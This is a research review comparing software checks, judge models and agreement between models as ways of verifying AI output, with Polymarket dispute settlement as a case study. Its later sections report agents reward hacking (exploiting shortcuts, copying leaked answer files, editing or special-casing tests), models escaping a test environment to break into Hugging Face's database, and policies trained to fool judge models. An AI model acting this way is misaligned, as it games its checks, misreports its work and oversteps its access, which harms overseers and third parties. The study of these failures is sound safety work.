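The clearest evidence in favour of discussion comes from groups of different models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a simulated chat room, where they exchanged messages of about seven words until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of disks in a photographed jar, the agreed figure had an average squared error of 0.164 (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. Discussion also helped them predict which of 100 machine-learning papers a conference had accepted and forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup.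 The researchers also tested groups of copies of one model on the jar and paper tasks, and these groups gained nothing from discussion.

Discussion can improve answers to these tasks more easily than it can improve a yes/no verdict. A group can reduce its error by moving its estimate from 300 disks to 350, even if no one knew the right answer, whereas a verdict is either right or wrong.

Different models also gave better verdicts in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Panels of judge models read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and decided which copy was defending the true statement. The researchers had told about half the judges to start from a false belief about the topic, so accuracy was close to 50% by design.

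Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it slightly in panels of seven copies. Among the copies, judges in the minority switched more often when they were right (16.5%) than when they were wrong (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they switched less often when they were right (11.1%) than when they were wrong (27.8%). The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

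*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports a much worse result for discussion, but its test can't support that result. Picking the best of five drafts won 82.5% of the time, while a structured debate won 13.8%. GPT-4o both picked the best draft and judged the contest, so the score largely measures whether GPT-4o picked the same draft again.

Together, these experiments suggest recording each model's independent answer before discussion starts. Discussion among different models may then improve the final answer, but only agreement among the first answers counts as evidence.

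### Choosing between the same answers

In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) compared an outside check, a judge model and a vote on the same sets of answers. The questions were about cause and effect, and many had several right answers. For example, to estimate a drug's effect from patient records, a researcher has to adjust for factors such as age that influence both who takes the drug and who recovers. More than one set of adjustments may be enough. Given a diagram of which factors affect which, software can test whether a proposed set is enough.

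Models wrote eight answers to each of 126 questions, and each method chose one answer per question. The software check chose a right answer 42.1% of the time. The judge model, the most common answer and a trained scoring model were each right about 30% of the time, and a larger judge with 72 billion parameters still did worse than the software check. The check took 1–8 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor.

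Voting failed here because the right answers were split among different versions. Suppose 60% of answers are right but spread evenly over four versions, and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each right version gets 15% of the vote, so the wrong answer wins, and collecting more answers makes that more certain. In 39% of the 576 sets with at least one right answer, the most common answer was wrong.

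In this test, the check and the grading applied the same rule, so the check couldn't be wrong about what counted as a valid set. The size of its advantage therefore shows how many right answers a correct check can recover that a judge and a vote miss. Vaidya and colleagues also found an advantage when models had to work out the diagram from a written description, where the check could apply the right rule to the wrong diagram.

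Comparisons between judges and votes have mixed results. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) gave a judge model the three most popular plans for a task, along with the specifications of the available tools. In 181 cases, the most popular plan was wrong but one of the other two was right. The judge picked the right plan in 90 of these cases, compared with 66 expected from guessing, but it also overturned 175 correct majority choices. The judge could tell good plans from bad ones to some extent, but the majority was right so often that the judge overturned more correct choices than it fixed wrong ones.

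Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that judges beat majority votes in some tests. They argue that ordinary judges lose track of long solutions and tend to side with the majority when they can see a 3–1 split. Their system finds the step where the solutions diverge and shows the judge mainly the next few steps of each. It beat a majority vote by up to 5 points and an ordinary judge by up to 3, though the average gains would be smaller.

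A developer can also combine the two methods by taking a vote among repeated verdicts from one judge. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how many invalid proofs a deliberately weak judge could reject while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones. On two of three sets of proofs, a single verdict could meet that limit only by accepting every proof. With 16 verdicts per proof, the judge rejected 38% and 36% of the invalid proofs in those two sets, so it still accepted most of them. On the third set, it rejected 69%, up from 54% with a single verdict. Part of the benefit is that a developer can adjust how many of the 16 verdicts must favor a proof for it to be accepted.

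### When two judges agree and a simple calculation shows they are wrong

Agreement between judge models can also give false confidence in a test itself. Xu (2026) wrote a 40-item benchmark for *The Oversight Gap*, in which each item had one value belonging to a user and another belonging to somebody else. The benchmark depended on a model that saw only one of the values being unable to tell which one it was. Two leading judge models reviewed the items and approved all 40.

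Xu then counted how often the other person's value was the larger or later one. With no bias, this should happen in about half of the pairs, but it happened in 25 of the 28 that could be ranked. The probability of a result at least that lopsided arising by chance is about 1 in 36,000. A model could therefore beat chance by guessing from the size of the value. Correcting the items overturned three of Xu's findings, including one where the models' score fell from 90% to 68.2%.

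No single pair looks wrong, since one of the two values has to be larger. The bias appears only when someone counts how often each value is larger across the pairs, which takes a few lines of code. Xu now assigns the two values at random, so neither can be systematically larger, and no judge has to confirm it.

### Accepting unanimous answers and sending people the rest

Agreement between models can be useful, but it isn't reliable enough to settle every question. When Kota's three models agreed without discussion, they were right 88.3% of the time. When they split 2–1, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Unanimous answers with an average confidence of at least 0.91 were right 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other unanimous answers. This high-confidence group covered 563 questions (47% of the total). When the models were split, confidence made almost no difference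 to accuracy.

A market could use this to settle some questions automatically and send the rest to its staff. If the staff made no mistakes, Kota's figures imply that accepting every unanimous answer would let through 114 wrong settlements and leave 211 questions for staff. Accepting only the confident ones would let through 12 wrong settlements but leave 626 questions. The 0.91 cut-off was the median confidence on these same questions, so it would need testing on new ones before anyone relied on the 97.9%.

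People seem to answer Polymarket questions more accurately than GPT-4o. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports 98.2% accuracy for the answers people submit to UMA, the system that settles Polymarket's questions. GPT-4o was right on 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions, although the two figures may not cover the same markets.

Disputed markets are harder to score, because traders can agree on what happened and still disagree about how the market should settle. In one market with over $200 million in trades, they argued over whether the jacket, shirt and trousers that Ukraine's president wore to a NATO summit counted as a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed markets, and the best model matched UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time. The researchers told the models to use only information from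 before the ruling, but a prompt can't ensure that the models complied.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict a dispute from the wording of a question. On a set where half of the markets had been disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time. A market therefore can't rely on a model to identify in advance which questions will be disputed, and needs another sign, such as disagreement between the answers.

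Disagreement between models is a poor guide to errors when a shared mistake makes them unanimous. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) gives an example in which nine models vote on a yes/no question. Normally each model is wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same faulty evidence and are wrong much more often. A separate checker, which is wrong 2% of the time, can review some of the votes.

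If faulty evidence makes each model wrong 80% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.9% of the final answers wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking the same number at random. If it makes them wrong 90% of the time, random checks do better, leaving 9.4% wrong compared with 10.0%, because the faulty evidence produces more unanimous errors. Under the 90% assumption, a 9–0 vote is wrong about 24% of the time and a 5–4 vote about 21%, compared with 10% and 26% under the 80% assumption. Choosing checks by how much error each is expected to remove leaves only 6.7% wrong in the 90% case, but this requires knowing how often the evidence fails and how badly. Without that knowledge, a system that sends split votes to people should also send them some randomly chosen unanimous ones.

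The amount of work left for people depends on the task. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, checks answers with rules and existing human labels where it can, sends the rest to a jury of judge models, and refers any the jury can't settle to native speakers. For a leading model, about 1,200–1,400 answers reach the jury, and 100–115 of those (roughly 8%) go on to native speakers. These figures exclude the extra human review the benchmark recommends for communities where the judges often disagree. The judges were also more lenient towards some models' answers than others', which can distort a ranking.

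### Strengths and costs side by side

| | Outside check | Judge model | Cross-model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | Accepts mistakes the check doesn't cover; rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Accepts wrong answers when it lacks knowledge or sources; overturns some right ones | Accepts shared mistakes; picks a wrong answer when several right ones divide the vote |
| Coverage | Claims with an answer key, tests, a formal statement or an observable outcome | Almost any claim | Questions whose answers software can match |
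| Delay | Milliseconds for simple software, days for a disputed market, years for a long forecast | One model call | One call per model, all at the same time; longer with discussion |
| Cost | Very little per claim once the check exists; much more if people must decide | About half a cent per market question in one deployed system | Roughly one judge's cost multiplied by the number of models |
| What it needs | A precise criterion that someone has tested | The relevant source or a reference answer, and labelled examples | Models that make different mistakes, and labelled questions to measure how different |

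Only three entries, all in the row on errors, are based on direct comparisons. Vaidya and colleagues ran all three sources on the same answers, which supports the entry on divided votes. The study of plans supports the entry on judges overturning right answers, and Kota's study supports the one on shared mistakes. The other entries draw on separate studies or follow from how each method works. None of these studies measured the cost and delay of all three sources on the same questions, so the table can't show which source gives the most accuracy for a given budget.

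## How do outside checks fail when a model gains by passing them?

When a model gains by passing a check, whether through training, selection or an instruction to get the highest score, it may find a way to pass without doing the work. This can happen in three ways. The check may measure less than its designer intended, for example when tests cover only part of the task. The model may have access to the check and read the answer key or edit the tests. Or the model may influence the evidence the check relies on, such as a web page or a price.

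### Checks that measure too little

A check with a gap can reward the wrong result even if no model is trying to cheat. Wahi describes a loop in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and software kept the version whose ratings came closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. Those 3s differed from the reference scores by an average of 0.92 points, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's ratings, so the system promoted the broken version, and only a human audit caught the error.

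Ordinary mistakes in an answer key also do more damage in a loop like this. Because of a data-processing bug, one key listed an agreement as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. An agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing and lost a mark, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In a one-off test, the agent would only have lost the mark.

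*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exploit a shortcut they could have ignored. Each agent received a table of data and had to write a program that predicts one column from the others. It could score its program on a public test as often as it liked, using an evaluator it wasn't allowed to edit. The researchers then scored the final program on hidden data. In each of three tasks, they built a shortcut into the public data and left it out of the hidden data.

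In one task, the rows come from sources such as users or devices, and each source has a fixed quirk that shifts its values. The measured features explain about 40% of the variation, the quirks another 40%, and the rest is random. The public test uses the same sources as the training data, so a program can look up a source's past values and account for about three quarters of the variation. The hidden data comes from new sources, so the lookup doesn't help. In another task, every row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.

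In the remaining task, the answers are coin flips, so an honest agent should find nothing to predict. A useless program can still score well by luck. The smallest public test has 20 rows, so if an agent tried ten useless programs with independent scores, the best would be right about 67% of the time on average.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs, half of which included a warning against shortcuts. Judge models classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the lookup task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips.

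| Agent | Reward hacking without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate isn't good evidence of restraint, because Kimi logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

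Not all of this is cheating in the everyday sense. Without the warning, agents had instructions to get the best score and not to use the public test's answers, but the instructions didn't rule out looking up sources. Someone who needed predictions for the same users or devices would be right to look them up. The 60.2% therefore partly measures how often the public score rewarded something the researchers didn't want. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, because the warning named duplicated rows and overlapping sources.

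The coin-flip figure may be too low. Agents often broke the instructions by using the public test's answers to choose between programs, but the researchers told the judges to count this only if it affected the final program.

The warning changed what agents wrote about the shortcut more than whether they used it. In runs where agents took the shortcut with and without the warning, they called the method invalid or questionable 26.5% of the time with the warning and 9.7% without it, but still submitted the program. A smaller experiment also asked agents to mark each attempt as valid or invalid. Among runs with logged attempts, the rate of reward hacking was 56.3% with this request and 55.6% without it.

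### How reliable were the verdicts on cheating?

The figures for BaitBench depend on two judge models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which reviewed each agent's code, its record of the run and its scores on the public and hidden data. They agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. A third model, GLM-5.2, agreed with Claude on 93.5% and with GPT on 96.4%. The first two judges differed most on the coin-flip task, where Claude flagged 11.7% of runs and GPT flagged 21.0%.

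Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult cases. Where the labels were clear and the two judges agreed, their verdict matched the person's in 18 of 23 cases. If the people were right, both judges made the same mistake in the other five. With so few cases, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 90%, and the result is weak evidence about easier runs. The researchers say they focused on cases where the judges disagreed, but their counts imply that this happened in only two of the 25 usable cases.

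The hidden data provides firmer evidence. On the two prediction tasks, the typical error in runs classed as reward hacking was about 1.0 higher on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with 0.01 higher in the other runs. The judges had seen these scores, so the gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but it does show that the flagged programs did worse on new data.

### Checks that the claimant can reach

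In some of Wahi's early tests, agents that reviewed contracts could open files from previous runs that contained the expected answers. Agents found the files and copied the answers. On one set of 47 cases, an agent scored 100% this way and 68.1% in a clean environment with no files or tools. Across six sets, the runs with leaked answers all scored 100% and the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, so the leak also hid large differences in ability.

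These are single runs on small sets, with models from one family. The clean runs also had no tools, so losing the tools rather than the answers may explain part of the gap.

A mistake in the tests exposed the leak. The answer key for one case listed a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal legal violation. No honest review would report that, so the highest honest score was 46 out of 47. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score. This works even when nobody knows how the agent got the answers, but an agent that recognised the planted case could fail it on purpose.

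OpenAI (2026) disclosed a far more serious case in July. The company was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit flaws in software. It had made them less likely to refuse such work, and the test environment had no direct internet access. The models escaped the environment, inferred that the company Hugging Face might store the test's solutions, and broke into Hugging Face's production database to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were intensely focused on solving the test.

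This test was unusual because it measured skill at breaking into systems. But it shows that how secure an answer key is depends on what the model being tested can do, so the key's protection may need strengthening as models improve.

Models can also learn to tamper with tests during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The researchers left a loophole that let a program replace the tests with its own. They didn't mention it in the prompt, but the model learned to use it.

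When the model began replacing the tests much more often, it was solving about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned less than half as much reward on average as replacing the tests. Including easier problems in the training reduced the behaviour, as one would expect if honest attempts then earned more reward.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It's usually hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that couldn't be passed honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one version a single test required a wrong result, and in the other two tests required different results for the same input. They told agents to follow the description,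 and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An honest agent would therefore fail every task, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test was wrong and 54% of those in which tests contradicted each other. On the shorter problems with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests even though they were told not to, while others left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

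The instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one. For o3, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% with a looser prompt to 33% with the strict one. One of the looser prompts told agents both to follow the description and to pass every test, which was impossible. The wording mattered much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

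Giving models the option to hand the task to a person worked better there. It reduced GPT-5's rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. The BaitBench warning may have had so little effect partly because agents had no comparable way to give up. BaitBench instructed them to keep experimenting until their time ran out and never to stop and ask.

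Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding them reduced the cheating rate almost to zero, since an agent can't easily match a wrong result it hasn't seen, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating. Letting agents read the tests but not change them didn't reduce performance on those tasks. It helped most with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still cheat by writing code for the particular inputs they saw.

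Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Letting models submit several times raised their average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

These rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have an honest solution. The models are also more than a year old. The design is still useful for testing judge models, because every passing attempt is known to be a shortcut. Judges caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on the shorter problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. That is another reason for caution about BaitBench's verdicts, although its judges had the hidden scores to help them.

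### Evidence that the claimant can influence

A complete and secure check can still give a wrong verdict if someone has altered the evidence. On 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden jumps in the evening temperature. According to DL News, the French weather service, Météo-France, examined one of its instruments and the sensor data and filed a complaint about tampering. A few new accounts on the prediction market Polymarket had won large bets on those days' temperatures.

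Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that one user won around $34,000 on an outcome priced at less than a 1% chance. At that price, contracts paying $34,000 would have cost less than $340. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that police were investigating by 23 April, but the tampering remained an allegation.

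The evidence is stronger for contracts on the price of bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied five-minute Polymarket contracts that settle on bitcoin's price. After Polymarket introduced them, bitcoin trading surged at settlement, and the price then reversed sharply. Traders were moving the price that decided their own bets, and they made large profits, mostly at the expense of small investors.

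The manipulation was largely absent from similar 15-minute contracts. Polymarket ended it in the five-minute contracts, without having to identify the manipulators, by settling them on the average price over 60 seconds. This presumably worked because holding a price up for a minute costs more than moving it for an instant.

The claimants in these cases were people, but an AI system could exploit the same weakness. For example, if a verifier checks claims by searching the web, a system that can publish web pages may be able to supply its own evidence.

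### When money depends on the verdict

The prediction market Polymarket also relies on financial penalties to protect a check. UMA, the system that settles its questions, requires a bond from anyone who proposes or challenges an answer, and penalises token holders who vote with the minority. Kota explains that the vote is meant to be safe because buying enough tokens to control it should cost more than anyone could gain from a false result.

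Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* gives the bond for a challenge as $750, a tiny amount compared with the largest bets. If a trader would gain $75,000 from a changed result and otherwise lose only the bond, a challenge with more than a 1% chance of succeeding is profitable on average. The bond therefore discourages pointless disputes over small sums, but it doesn't deter challenges that are unlikely to succeed when a large sum is at stake.

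Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found challenges in 0.31% of 529,408 Polymarket markets with a settlement record, and those challenged markets had 8.6% of the group's trading volume. This disproportionate share doesn't show that the challenges were opportunistic, since larger markets also have more people watching for mistakes.

Some disputes are about what a question means. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that Polymarket delayed payouts in March 2026 on a market with more than $115 million in bets because traders disagreed about whether Iran's supreme leader had been "out" by 28 February. The market about the Ukrainian president's suit first settled as "yes" and then, after a vote, as "no". Both results led to accusations of manipulation, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy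 Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

In a more worrying case, a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would sign a mineral deal with Donald Trump settled as "yes" in March 2025, although no deal existed. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* repeats an allegation that one person used three accounts to cast about 25% of the votes. *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* recounts that Polymarket gave no refunds and that UMA later allowed only 37 vetted addresses to propose results. The new rule did not change who could vote.

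A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other voters must have supported the false result too. UMA gave them a reason to, because it penalizes voters in the minority even when they are right. A voter who knows that the answer is "no" but expects "yes" to win can avoid the penalty by voting "yes".

This also makes a lopsided vote hard to interpret. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power supported "no" on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by the end of May. The evidence may have been clear, but voters also discuss disputes openly before voting, so they can often tell which side is likely to win.

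A Wall Street Journal analysis, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In nearly one in five disputes over the past year, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

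A single voter with a stake in the outcome may not have changed any result, so these figures are stronger evidence that voters could manipulate results than that they did. But the figures weaken the argument that corrupting the vote would cost too much. A large token holder who has bet on the outcome already has the votes, and an attacker who buys tokens can try to resell them afterwards.

Clearer criteria reduce disputes but don't necessarily reduce manipulation. Mahrous found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high in markets with no identifiable source as in markets that settle on an automatic feed. The odds were also 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. These are correlations, and they are too weak to predict individual disputes. More importantly, the Paris and bitcoin markets both settled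 on a precise measurement. When the source is precise, traders have less to argue about, but anyone who wants to cheat also knows exactly which number to change.

### Are outside checks the safest source?

A common argument for outside checks is that a model can't pass a test by being persuasive. Wahi makes a version of this argument and wants software checks to be able to overrule a judge model in every case. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, a judge approved six changes that lowered an agent's score when the tests ran again, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system reversed all six. The judge only read the changes, so it couldn't tell how they would work in practice.

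But the same project's tests had also given perfect scores to agents that copied the answers. An outside check is reliable only to the extent that it covers what matters and the claimant can't alter it or its evidence. Securing the check doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, as BaitBench's protected evaluator did, and thorough tests don't help if the agent can read the answers.

These experiments show that outside checks differ enormously from one another, but none put an outside check and a judge model under the same pressure, so they don't show that outside checks are safer in general. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came close to meeting both conditions, because its one-line statement was already in a public library and independent checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof. Coding agents are harder to check this securely, because they do better work when they can see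 the tests.

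## What happens to a judge model when another model is trained to satisfy it?

A judge model accepts some wrong answers, and training another model to satisfy it rewards that model for giving more of them. Several experiments in 2026 trained models this way and compared the judge's verdicts with an answer key or a stronger judge. In most of them, the judge accepted many more answers after training, but the number of correct answers rose little or not at all.

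### More approval, no more right answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou trained it on pairs of answers to the same problem, one it had accepted and one it had rejected, to make the accepted kind more likely. Zhou then gave the model 1,319 new problems and compared its final answers with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training had used.

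Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the model's answers, although only 20.9% were right. After training, it accepted 93.8%, and 20.2% were right. The judge was very lenient from the start, so the gap between the two figures was already 51 points before training widened it to 74.

The model was judging its own work and might simply have become more lenient, so Zhou showed the answers to a copy of the model from before training. On 128 of the problems, the unchanged copy's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves must have become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

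In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key instead of answers that the judge passed. The judge's pass rate barely changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's rewards, not the training method, caused the inflation.

The new wrong answers also got past judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
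|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect of the three. Llama's discrimination fell by 19 points, even though it looks the most resistant. Its false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, but it also started rejecting more of the right answers.

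This doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### How far can a judge overstate accuracy?

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *F* the judge's false-positive rate and *M* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share *a*(1 − *M*) of all answers correctly and a share (1 − *a*)*F* wrongly, so:

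pass rate − accuracy = *a*(1 − *M*) + (1 − *a*)*F* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*F* − *aM*

The last term can only reduce the gap, and *F* can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. This limit exists because a judge overstates accuracy by accepting wrong answers, and it can't accept more wrong answers than there are. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the gap for Zhou's model came within about 6 points of it.

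Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model of this size normally does much better on school mathematics. With reasoning on and a related set of problems, its accuracy before training was 84%, which limited the gap to 16 points, and the gap reached 9.

A judge that overstates accuracy only slightly can still be poor at catching wrong answers. In the run with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. It overstated accuracy less mainly because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

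Low accuracy also occurs without any special format, when a model works on problems that are hard for it. Zhou did no training, but had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, with its reasoning on, and then submit one that its own judge accepted. With one program to choose from, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed hidden tests. With 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose from 27% to 29%.

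### Why three judges were little better than one

Zhou also tried a panel that passed an answer only if judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all accepted it. In the run shown in the table, this panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training (the average over three runs was 65%). Llama alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two judges made little difference. By then each judge accepted so many wrong answers that all three would have accepted 47% of them even if their errors had been independent, and shared errors account for the other 8 points.

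Zhou explains the shared errors by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. For example, if half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest, each judge has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, three such judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they all respond to plausibility, they do so 36.5% of the time, which is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

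Whatever the numbers, a unanimous panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would, provided that greater plausibility never makes a judge less likely to accept and the judges have nothing else in common. Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem, because under any rule where an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection, more plausible wrong answers can't lower the panel's false-positive rate and will usually raise it. The argument doesn't cover a judge that runs the code or looks up a source, because its verdict depends on more than how the answer looks.

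Using the panel's approval as the training reward was even worse. Accuracy didn't change, but the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a fourth judge, which Zhou had kept out of the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that judge models share errors even when no model is trained against them. Training a model against a panel of judges then rewards it for exploiting those shared errors, so a false-positive rate measured before training will be too low.

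### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of these problems when it wasn't shown a proposed answer, but as a judge it accepted most of the wrong answers. Telling it to solve the problem itself before giving a score didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing, and letting it accept only a match, reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the proposed answer throughout. That test used 128 problems, so the judge probably accepted just one wrong answer. In a stricter version, run on all 1,319 problems, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. It accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

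A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate, which was 7% here. The actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, which suggests that the judge's supposedly independent solution mostly followed the answer it was judging.

The method was also tested as a training reward, and it prevented the inflation. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

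Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma experiment, a judge that could see the answer it was scoring could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the one that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and reason step by step. Zhou didn't test the two with equal token limits in that experiment.

The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. On the programming problems, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it raised the gap from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Krumdick and colleagues found the same weakness in judges that write their own reference answers. The method also needs final answers short enough for software to match, so it can't yet judge an essay or a research plan.

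So it works best when the judge is much better at the task than the policy. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems with reasoning on, while the policy solved 20% with reasoning off, so the judge was in effect writing an answer key for a weaker model. A developer training its strongest model may not have a much better model to use as the judge.

### Does the judge's ability matter, or its lead over the policy?

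A model in training might learn to exploit its judge because the judge is poor in absolute terms, or because the model has become too capable for it. In the first case, a good judge should remain reliable with stronger models too. In the second, the judge has to keep improving as the model does. Kenton and colleagues, who study debate as a remedy, argue that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

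*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared 12 pairings of a fixed judge and a policy, the model being trained, on school mathematics. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of a held-out set of problems, respectively. Each judge was given a problem and a solution and answered yes or no, and the policy's reward depended on the probability of "yes".

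Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers before training, then tracked the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at that threshold. This table shows eight of the pairings. Its last column gives the number of training steps before the false-positive rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%.

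| Judge | Policy size | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 192 (estimate) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% | 54% | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
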